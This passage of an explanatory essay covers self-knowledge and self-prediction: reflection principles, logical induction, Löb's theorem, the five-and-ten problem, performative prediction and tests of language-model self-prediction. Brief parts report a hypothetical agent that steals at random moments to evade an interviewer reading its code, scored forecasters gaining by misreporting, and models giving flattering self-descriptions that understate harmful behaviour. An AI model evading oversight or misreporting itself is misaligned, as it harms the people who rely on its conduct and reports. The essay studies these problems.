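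The oracle lets an agent reach further levels of knowing that it knows by removing the borderline cases. Digital circuits do something similar when they wait for a voltage to settle before reading it. Each level therefore requires an additional *k* only for agents whose possible states lie close together without a gap. Where there is a gap, an agent may know that it knows at every level without being any safer than before.

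### Deferring to a credence one cannot identify

Philosophers use "credence" for a degree of belief. An agent that is unsure which credence its evidence supports can still try to be guided by that credence. A natural rule is Rational Reflection. If *P* is the agent's credence and *R*(*q*) is whatever credence in *q* is rational for it, the rule is

*P*(*q* | *R*(*q*) = *c*) = *c*

In words, on the supposition that 60% is the rational credence in rain, one should be 60% confident of rain.

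The unmarked clock breaks this rule. Let *k* be 1 again, and ask whether the hand is at an odd number. If it is at an even number such as 20, the viewer cannot exclude 19, 20 or 21, so her rational credence in "odd" is 2/3. If it is at an odd number such as 19, her rational credence is 1/3. So if she supposes that her rational credence is 2/3, she should be certain that the hand is not at an odd number. Williamson proves that in finite models like this one, Rational Reflection holds only if the positions fall into separate groups, as they would for someone who could see only which twelfth of the dial the hand was in.

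Adam Elga's *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013) offers a repair. Elga points out that the rational credences may themselves be unsure whether they are the rational ones, whereas an agent that supposes them to be rational has extra information. It should therefore give them the same information before deferring to them:

*P*(*q* | *R* = *P*′) = *P*′(*q* | *R* = *P*′)

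Suppose *P*′ are the credences that are rational when the hand is at 20. If we update them on the fact that they are the rational ones, they give "odd" a credence of 0, which is correct. This removes the conflict with modesty.

But under this rule, following the evidence can be worse than guessing. Suppose the viewer can bet a dollar at even odds on "odd" or on "even". If the hand is at an even number, two of the three positions she cannot exclude are odd, so she bets on "odd" and loses. If it is at an odd number, she bets on "even" and loses. She would win half the time if she bet without looking. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* presents the objection that such arguments treat ideal agents as subject to systematic error, which here makes her lose every bet. By contrast, if an ordinary instrument's reading is equally likely to be one step low, exact or one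 step high, someone who reads 20 and bets on "odd" wins two times in three.

Kevin Dorst, who is not the Dorst who wrote on contrarian devices, looks for a rule between these two. In a draft of *Evidence* (2016), he argues that Rational Reflection is too strong, because it rules out any real uncertainty about what one's evidence supports, and that Elga's rule is too weak. His own proposal is called Trust. In its simplest form it says that

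*P*(*q* | *R*(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

so that on the supposition that the rational credence in rain is at least 60%, one should be at least 60% confident of rain. The clock viewer violates this, because supposing that her rational credence in "odd" is at least 2/3 makes her certain of "even". Dorst shows in the later version of *Evidence* that Trust is exactly what is needed for it always to be worth using free evidence, which the viewer would do better to refuse.

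Someone who satisfies Trust can still be unsure which credences her evidence supports. Suppose the warming woman's evidence makes it 80% likely that she feels cold when she does, and 40% likely when she doesn't, and she is not sure which credence is rational. If she supposed that the rational credence was at least 80%, she would be certain that she feels cold, because it is that high only when she does. That is more confidence than Trust requires and more than Rational Reflection allows. If she fetches a coat whenever she is more likely than not to be cold, she decides correctly in both cases without being certain how she feels or what her evidence supports.

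If she could read the figure of 80% exactly and knew that it appeared only when she felt cold, she could not stay uncertain about whether she felt cold. A program can usually read its own credences exactly, though whether a computable reasoner can hold consistent probabilities about its own probabilities is a separate problem. The remaining doubt would be whether the program's evidence supports the number it has stored. Dorst thinks that disagreement can make such doubt reasonable. If a second, equally reliable program has stored 60% from the same data, there is good reason to doubt whether the first program's 80% is right, even though the first program can read that number perfectly.

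## Can a computable reasoner find a consistent view of itself?

A program can normally look up its own credences, but this causes trouble when a sentence is about those credences. Suppose Annie is such a program and considers the sentence "Annie's credence in this sentence is below one half." If her credence is 0.3, the sentence is true, and if it is 0.7, the sentence is false. The philosopher Michael Caie uses a sentence of this kind to argue that nobody can both obey the laws of probability and always know their own credences. Logicians have since found ways for a reasoner to come very close to doing both. One of these is a program that could in principle run, and the remaining difficulty is how much computing it takes.

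### Caie's sentence

Suppose Annie's credence in the sentence is at least one half, and she is certain that it is. She is then certain that the sentence is false, so by the laws of probability her credence in it should be 0. Now suppose her credence is below one half, and she is certain of that. She is then certain that the sentence is true, so her credence should be 1. So she has to either break the laws of probability or be less than certain of her own credence.

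Caie came to such problems from the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In *Paradox and Belief* (2011), he argued that certain treatments of the liar and similar paradoxes lead to surprising conclusions about what rational agents believe. He later argued that it can be rational to break the laws of probability. Suppose a sentence says that Annie's credence in it is below 0.5, and we score her credences in the sentence and its negation by their squared errors. If she obeys the laws, her two credences add up to 1, and she does best by setting both to 0.5. The sentence is then false, and her total error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she kept her credence in the sentence at 0.5 but raised her credence in its negation to 1, her total error would be only 0.25.

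Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, describes a related argument by Caie. Bas van Fraassen had derived the laws of probability from the principle that credences are irrational if one can tell in advance that they could not be calibrated. Caie argues that this principle has unwelcome consequences for an agent with a credence in a sentence like Annie's.

One could object that, in these arguments, Annie does better by influencing the facts, when a belief is supposed to fit them. That may be a good answer to the argument from accuracy, but it doesn't help with the original contradiction, which involves no scores. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about such sentences, but Annie may not be able to keep her judgement suspended. If suspending judgement means having no credence in the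 sentence, then she has no credence below one half, so the sentence is false, and she seems able to work this out.

### Knowing one's probabilities to within an interval

In 2013 Paul Christiano and three co-authors kept the laws of probability and slightly weakened Annie's knowledge of herself. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent language capable of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a liar sentence. Christiano and his co-authors asked whether such a language could instead have a symbol *P* for the probability that a reasoner gives to each of its sentences. Their rule for self-knowledge is that, for all fractions *a* and *b*,

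if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1

The reasoner is therefore certain that its probability for φ lies in any open interval (one without its endpoints) that actually contains it. These intervals can be as narrow as we like, but none is a single point.

Suppose Annie follows this rule. If her probability for the sentence were 0.3, she would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.5, and therefore that the sentence was true. If it were 0.7, she would be certain that it was between 0.5 and 0.8, and therefore that the sentence was false. Both cases are contradictory, as before. But if her probability is 0.5, every open interval around it includes numbers above and below one half. She is certain that her probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but she can still consistently give even odds that it is below one half. We can see from outside that it is not, but she can never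 be certain of this.

The rule would fail if it covered intervals that include their endpoints. If Annie gave the sentence a probability of 0.5, she would then be certain that her probability was at least 0.5 and at most 0.6, so she would be certain that the sentence was false.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities follows the rule for every sentence at once and obeys the laws of probability. Their proof uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem as the existence proof for reflective oracles. Like that proof, it gives no way to compute the assignment, and in this case no program could. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of its premises. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so Annie would have to be certain of it before doing any calculation.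 She would need the same certainty about everything else that follows from the axioms, and no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it follows.

### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) construct a program that approaches such beliefs over time. They imagine a market that sells a share in each mathematical sentence. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Every day the program publishes new prices, while a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Some of the sentences are about the program's own prices.

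A trader is a program that buys and sells shares to profit from mistakes in the prices. Its time to choose trades on day *n* is limited, and the limit grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. We value its shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits what the theorem-prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents a day once the sentence was proved. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

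This requirement has many consequences. For example, a logical inductor can learn patterns in long computations without waiting for them to finish. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. By day *n*, the inductor learns to expect one of these outputs from run number *n*, even if that run would take far longer. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits of π, it also learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%.

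The traders must also respond continuously to prices, so that a very small change in price never causes a sudden change in what they buy. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 80 cents. The trader would buy one share at any price below 80 cents, sell one share at any other price, and profit whatever the price was. A continuous trader might instead buy 5 × (0.8 − *x*) shares at a price of *x* dollars, where a negative number means a sale, and so do nothing at 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as letting traders see prices only to a finite precision. The restriction has the same purpose as the open intervals.

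To set the prices, the program makes a list of efficient traders, gives each one a limited budget, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It includes more of the list each day. It then looks for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Let *T*(*x*) be the number of shares the large trader would buy at price *x*. For a single sentence, the program needs a fixed point of the rule

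*x* → max(0, min(1, *x* + *T*(*x*)))

which raises the price if the trader is buying, lowers it if the trader is selling, and keeps it between 0 and 1. At a fixed point the trader does nothing, buys at a full dollar or sells for nothing, so it cannot profit. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point because the orders are continuous.

Applying the rule repeatedly may not find the fixed point. With the continuous trader above, a price that starts at 90 cents moves to 40 cents, then to a dollar, and then alternates between zero and a dollar forever. The program therefore tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the large trader can gain no more than 2^−*n* dollars on day *n*, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

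### What the inductor learns about its own prices

The introspection theorem concerns a series of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down efficiently. Let δ be a margin that shrinks towards zero over time. If today's price for today's sentence is inside an interval by more than δ, the inductor is nearly certain that it is inside, and if the price is outside by more than δ, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not inside. The remaining doubt also shrinks towards zero.

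Suppose the margin is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9. If the price is 0.75, an inductor that has run for long enough is nearly certain that its price is in the interval, but at 0.71, which is less than 0.02 from the endpoint, the theorem gives no guarantee. The inductor has something like Williamson's margin for error about its own beliefs, even though it has no faulty sense organ. Williamson's woman cannot narrow her margin by thinking for longer, whereas the inductor's margin tends to zero as it keeps running.

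Garrabrant and colleagues consider a new sentence every day, each true if and only if its own price that day is below 80 cents. They prove that the prices converge to 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true. A trader could buy a share at such a price, wait until the theorem-prover had worked out that day's price and confirmed the sentence, and then buy another. The trader would gain at least 21 cents each time and never risk more than 79 cents, so its total profit would grow without limit. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could make money in the same way by selling shares that never pay.

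In the long run, the price has to be just below 80 cents on roughly four days in five and at or just above 80 cents on the rest. Strictly, the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. The pattern also has to look random to every efficient trader. If the price were above 80 cents on every fifth day, a trader could sell on those days and buy on the others. This standard is stricter than continuous calibration, since a trader that tracks the date could easily exploit Foster and Hart's alternating forecasts.

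If we replace 80 cents with 50, this gives an approximate answer to Annie's problem that a program can compute. On each day she is nearly certain that her probability is very close to one half, but she cannot tell which side of one half it is on. Anyone who has to act on the sentence that day has only those odds. Later she can look up the exact number, because the truth of yesterday's sentence no longer depends on what she thinks about it.

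### Trusting later beliefs without a proof

Suppose a robot takes only actions it has proved to be safe, and it is considering a plan that relies on what it will prove tomorrow. To show that the plan is safe, it seems to need a proof that everything it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove this about itself. If the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. The robot can therefore establish the reliability of its own proofs only for claims it can already prove. In particular, a proof of "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would lead to a proof of "0 = 1", so no such theory can prove its own consistency.

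Löb's argument uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then φ". If the theory proves *L*, it also proves that *L* is provable, and from these two it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out within the theory, so the theory proves that if *L* is provable, then φ is provable. Now suppose the theory also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Then it proves "if *L* is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to *L*. So the theory proves *L*, and therefore φ.

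A logical inductor relies on its later beliefs without proving that they are right. Roughly, for any probability *p*,

*P*_now(φ | *P*_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*, approximately

For example, the inductor might give a claim a probability of 20% today. But its probability today for the claim, given that it will assign the claim more than 95% next month, is at least about 95%. Dorst's Trust principle has the same form, but uses the rational credence instead of the inductor's later probability.

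The actual theorem needs a gradual threshold because the inequality is false for some self-referential sentences. Let φ be "next month my probability for this sentence will be below one half." If next month's probability is at least one half, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor gives φ a probability of almost 0, whereas the inequality requires at least one half. If it supposes only that next month's probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives φ a probability of about one half. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this desirable, since an agent should not defer to its later self on the kind of question its later self is bound to handle badly.

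If a robot can act on high probabilities, self-trust can largely replace a proof of reliability. But the theorem covers series of claims in the long run, so it gives no guarantee about a particular claim on a particular day. It also covers only beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. A robot might therefore trust the probabilities it will assign tomorrow and still have good reason to doubt how it will act on them.

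Self-trust does not provide the missing proof of consistency either. Suppose the theorem-prover uses the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that no proof of a contradiction has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. A reasoner that assumed consistency until someone found a contradiction would do as well on this test, but it would go on trusting inconsistent axioms for a long time. The inductor learns to distrust inconsistent sets of axioms if a program can list them efficiently, often long before the theorem-prover reaches a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to the Peano axioms being consistent does not approach 1.

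### The cost of finding a fixed point

Reflective oracles are consistent from the start, but no program can compute one. Suppose a program could estimate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. We could then write a program *M* that runs this estimate on the query (*M*, 1/2) and outputs 0 if the result is above one half, and 1 otherwise. *M* tosses no coins and consults no oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 0 or 1. The estimate is accurate enough to tell these two cases apart, so *M* outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. Leike and colleagues note that an argument of this kind rules out computable reflective oracles.

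Wyeth and colleagues show that the environments describable with a suitable limit-computable oracle include all the computable ones and are all limit-computable. But an agent that approximated such an oracle would have to act on guesses that might still change. An inductor, by contrast, finishes calculating each day's prices on that day, so an agent can use them immediately, although they are not perfectly consistent.

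For a limited set of queries, an agent could instead look for a Nash equilibrium of the game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct from those queries. If there are *n* queries and each program consults the oracle at most *B* times, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Each query has one main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. It also has *B* players who copy that probability, one for each possible call, and *B* more who keep the copies accurate. With one query and one call, this gives the three players in the game for the contrarian program *L*.

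The copies allow for programs that may get different answers when they repeat a query. Suppose *M* submits the query (*M*, 1/2) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If *r* is the probability that the oracle answers 1, *M* outputs 1 with probability (1 − *r*)². This probability must equal 1/2 by the usual argument, so *r* is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The five-player game has an irrational solution, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate it.

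Larger sets are a more serious problem. Ten queries with up to three calls each already give a game with 70 players. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding equilibria is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. PPAD contains search problems that always have a solution, often for the same reason that Brouwer's theorem holds, but the solution may be hard to find. Later work extended the result to two-player games and to close approximations of an equilibrium. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for the hardest problems in PPAD.

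This matters for self-prediction because the translation works in both directions. Agents that consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, so a fast general method for finding the oracle's answers would also be a fast general method for solving games. If the common belief is right, no method can quickly find consistent self-predictions for every large set of programs that refer to one another. But this difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and we found the answer for *L* in a few lines. An agent that needs to forecast one number about itself, reacts continuously to the forecast, and can work out its reaction to any given forecast can quickly close in on a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range to search.

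Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the need for exact fixed points, but their search is still extremely slow. They call its running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the possible prices. In a simplified case where the traders deal in only 20 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices. For each list it tries, the program as described checks all of the roughly one million ways to label the 20 sentences true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Allowing only traders that run for less time could speed up the search, but the inductor would then miss more patterns, including patterns in its own beliefs.

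### What more computing time does not fix

Annie's contradiction no longer rules out a coherent reasoner that knows itself well. It now limits how precisely and how soon the reasoner can know its own credences, and how much computing time this takes. Annie can narrow the range for her current credence as far as she likes and learn the exact figure later. She can also predict contrarian programs, as long as she accepts probabilities. She still cannot know a credence exactly at the same time as a sentence's truth value jumps in response to it. Löb's theorem also still applies, because an inductor's confidence in its later beliefs is not a proof that they are sound.

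An agent also cannot know in general how long to wait for its beliefs to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every logical inductor. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence and any price below a dollar, a deadline after which the sentence's price would always be above that level. We could then decide whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that was still too low after its deadline. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof, and if it isn't, its price settles below a dollar and is eventually too low after some deadline. No program can decide provability for theories of this kind, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

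Some true generalisations also stay uncertain forever. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable procedure can have fully coherent beliefs in the limit and also approach certainty in every true generalisation about numbers as it checks more numbers and finds no exception. For example, suppose an agent's main control loop will never stop, but its axioms are too weak to prove this. A logical inductor can become nearly certain that the loop will not stop within the next trillion steps, or within any other number of steps it can calculate, but its probability that the loop will stop at some point never falls to zero.

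## Do ordinary agents meet predictions that undermine themselves?

Someone who wants to finish work on time may decide how hard to try based on whether they expect to succeed. If they expect to miss the deadline, they may start early and meet it, and if they expect to meet it, they may relax and miss it. A prediction can therefore undermine itself even when nobody wants to prove it wrong and no device is built to contradict it.

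Demski and Garrabrant argue that self-reference causes trouble for embedded agents in general, whether or not anyone is trying to outwit them. A map is part of the territory it describes, so changing the map changes the territory. In MIRI's example, someone maps the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders see the map before they finish and set out to make it wrong. Players of rock-paper-scissors run into the same difficulty just by trying to win.

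### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem involves only one agent, which can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*." If it finds a proof of such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10.

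If the search for a proof is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more. Let *S* be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of *S*. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent can prove this implication too, and by Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if *S* is provable, *S* is true" also proves *S*. The agent therefore finds a proof of *S* and takes the $5.

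The agent predicts its own action correctly, and its proof is valid, so more thinking would not help. Its mistake is about an action it never takes, like the mistake of the island agent that stayed ashore because it undervalued jumping. The example therefore shows that accurate self-knowledge can lead to a bad choice, but it doesn't reveal a new limit on how well an agent can know itself.

The problem can arise even when the agent's program doesn't make $10 a default. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for a proof of what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action according to the first one it finds. When the world's program is simple, the agent takes the $10. But if we rewrite that program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent finds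 the spurious one first.

A related problem affects agents that evaluate an action by supposing that they take it. This method gives no value for an action that the agent is certain not to take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that even when the method does give a value, that value can depend on irrelevant facts about what would have caused the agent to take the action.

### What the repairs cost

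If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own hardware, it can always answer what would happen if it took a given action, but the answer can still be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes a left-hand path worth $5 over a right-hand path worth $10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably wreck itself and get nothing. When the agent supposes that it goes right, it concludes that it must be damaged, so it goes left, even though all its probabilities are accurate. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this five-and-ten problem can still reason the same faulty way about the case where it does.

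Forced exploration works better. An agent that sometimes acts at random, like the one Kim and Lee analyse, will eventually take the $10 and learn what it pays. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must be unable to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions differently and learn nothing about the rest. They suggest having the agent switch to a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This deliberately builds a mild contrarian device into the agent and limits how confident its self-predictions can be.

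Exploration can also measure the effect of a rare random action when the agent needs to know the effect of a policy. In one of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only in rare random moments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may decide that a single lapse isn't worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is profitable, even though an agent that stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

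A third repair deals directly with the spurious proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that must be willing to defy any proof that it will take a given action. Suppose that before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it can. A proof of *S* would let it prove this, because the world's program pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10, and *S* is consistent with that only if the agent never takes it. The agent would then take the $10 and make *S* false. So if its axioms prove only truths, no proof of *S* is short enough for it to find. With the same check for the $5, the agent takes the $10, but it can no longer prove in advance what it will do, although someone with time for longer proofs still can.

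So an agent with no wish to be unpredictable may have a good reason to defy predictions of what it will choose. This is the best argument that self-reference matters outside contrived cases. But the five-and-ten agent is an unusual design, and Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried that inferring their own actions will trouble intelligent machines. They use the example to show that nobody has a good account of what it means to consider an action one will not take. People somehow manage to do this. Someone about to take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", an odd prediction, and still choose correctly.

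### An agent that keeps a summary of itself

On a more relaxed view of self-reference, the physical world contains no loop, since each event depends on earlier ones. The loop appears only when an agent too small to store every detail compresses its description of the world and writes, in effect, "here is something that runs this model". Such a model is easy to define with the technique that lets a program contain its own text. Expanding it completely would take forever, but the agent can expand only the parts that a question requires. For example, a courier's model of the city includes the courier, who has a model of the city. She can estimate whether she will be home by six from her usual speed and the number of parcels left, without expanding the inner model.

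On this view, the argument that an agent is too small to hold a complete model of itself proves less than it seems to. The same behaviour can have descriptions of very different lengths, so being part of a world does not stop an agent from containing an exact program for that world. The agent might have such a program, with a component that behaves just as the agent does, without knowing that it *is* that component. Its description of the world would then be complete, but it would still have to work out which part of the world it controls.

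The agent could also store only a policy self-model, but if it ruled out ever looking inside itself, it could learn nothing from a brain scan or a fault report. It seems better to keep the summary and leave the details open to revision.

This is a good answer to worries about size. It does not solve the five-and-ten problem, because that agent has its complete program and can represent itself without difficulty. It also leaves open which questions a self-containing model can answer. If the courier asks which route she will take, and the model's answer depends on which route she expects to take, expanding the model further may never produce an answer. Game theory suggests that many such questions have efficient solutions, but it is unclear how to find them with a general method that is always correct and always finishes.

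### When retraining settles

Banks, schools and traffic services issue forecasts that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic developed a general theory of such "performative" predictions. They study what happens when a forecaster replaces a model that no longer fits the data and the new model changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

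Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to a school. Suppose that 70% of the pupils who did well last year would pass this year's exam if the school gave them all a forecast of 50%. Each point added to the forecast encourages them and raises their chance of passing by a quarter of a point. If the school first forecasts 50%, then 70% pass. If it then forecasts 70%, 75% pass, and if it forecasts 75%, 76.25% pass. The forecasts settle at about 76.7%, because each round shrinks the gap between the forecast and the pass rate to a quarter of its previous size.

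Retraining settles here because the effect of a forecast is smaller than the change in the forecast. The general condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. Retraining minimises a loss, which is the penalty for errors. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Otherwise, it may never converge. A loss with no minimum curvature can also prevent convergence, however weakly the forecasts influence the data. With one such loss, the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

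How strongly a forecast affects the outcome can vary within a single problem. In a bank-run example from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Near 60%, each extra point in the forecast raises that chance by about 1.2 points. A newspaper that started at 61% and kept revising its forecast to match the resulting chance would therefore end up at 90%, while one that started at 59% would end up at 10%.

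Real institutions also react abruptly when a prediction crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, with students just below it more likely to graduate than those just above. Like the person with the deadline, the schools are using the forecast as intended and have no interest in refuting it.

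If the outcome's response to the forecast has a jump, there may be no stable model. Suppose an event never happens after a forecast above 1/2 and always happens otherwise. A forecaster that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. One that averages all past outcomes, starting from a forecast of 0, then forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, converging to 1/2.

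Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind, with no assumption about how people respond. It covers any learner whose average loss is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent meet this condition when the loss is convex. If such a learner picks at random among the models it has used, the mixture is approximately stable, and it gets closer to stable as the number of rounds grows.

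This removes the need for weak influence, but the forecasts can be uninformative, as they can be under calibration. In the example, the event always happens after a forecast of exactly 1/2 and never happens after a slightly higher one, so every forecast is about as uninformative as a coin toss. The mixture is stable only because no single model would have done better on the same data. Finding a single stable model is harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the problem becomes PPAD-hard, like finding a Nash equilibrium, almost as soon as the sensitivity passes the threshold.

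The theory identifies which reactions to a prediction are harmless, but not how common each kind is. Applied to self-prediction, it suggests that a person whose effort changes slightly with their expectations can reach an accurate forecast by trial and error. A person who does nothing until a forecast looks bad, and then works all night, is more like the Wisconsin schools.

### Forecasts with an "if"

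Such a person could instead ask what will happen if they start today and if they don't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show when this works. In their simplified example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast gives many Covid cases a chance above one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single forecast is correct. But the pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the government does, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing. When we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence in this way.

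An agent needs conditional forecasts to plan, and they avoid the contradiction in predicting its own choice. However, they bring back the five-and-ten problem. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions that can occur from forecasts that are also correct for conditions that cannot. For an agent that keeps taking the $5, "If I take the $10, I get $0" is correct only in the first sense, and the agent can never discover the error from experience.

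Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honest forecasts either. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters in such a way that they do best by reporting their real beliefs, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. In the school example, the forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 90%, although only 80% of the pupils would then pass. This forecast is 10 percentage points too high, but it raises the pass rate and so makes the results less uncertain. Its expected squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the honest forecast of 76.7%.

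*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. It also simulates 948 randomly chosen ways a report might affect five possible outcomes. On average, the difference between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was about as large as the change from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

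When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules make the best report as close to honest as one likes. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven. An expert might lose millions of dollars by misreporting a probability near two thirds, but only a few cents by misreporting one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The incentive to exaggerate disappears if the forecaster treats the outcome as given. It nearly disappears in a market with many small traders, because none of them can move the price enough to profit from influencing events.

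The same incentive could affect an agent that scores its self-predictions. The agent could improve its score by learning more about itself or by becoming easier to predict, and a score based only on accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

### Language models that predict themselves

Researchers can measure self-prediction in language models by asking a model what it would do and then observing its behaviour in thousands of cases. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine kinds of behaviour in small and frontier models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. The model predicted these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

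| What predicted the model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
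| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models had a rough idea of how AI systems behave but little knowledge of themselves. Their answers fitted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

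These experiments measure accuracy in ordinary conditions and cannot test the impossibility theorems. Each model makes its prediction in one conversation and acts in another without seeing the prediction, so the prediction cannot undermine itself. Other models' behaviour predicted the same rates fairly well, so the rates were predictable, and a lack of knowledge explains the models' low scores on their own rates more simply than paradox does. A direct test of self-undermining would have to compare how a model acts when it has seen its own prediction and when it has not.

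Models do better at predicting a single response. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with 30,000 examples in which a model had to predict some property of its next answer, such as its second word. Accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. But the correlation between Llama's descriptions of its general behaviour and what it did rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one's next answer is evidently a different skill from having a good policy self-model.

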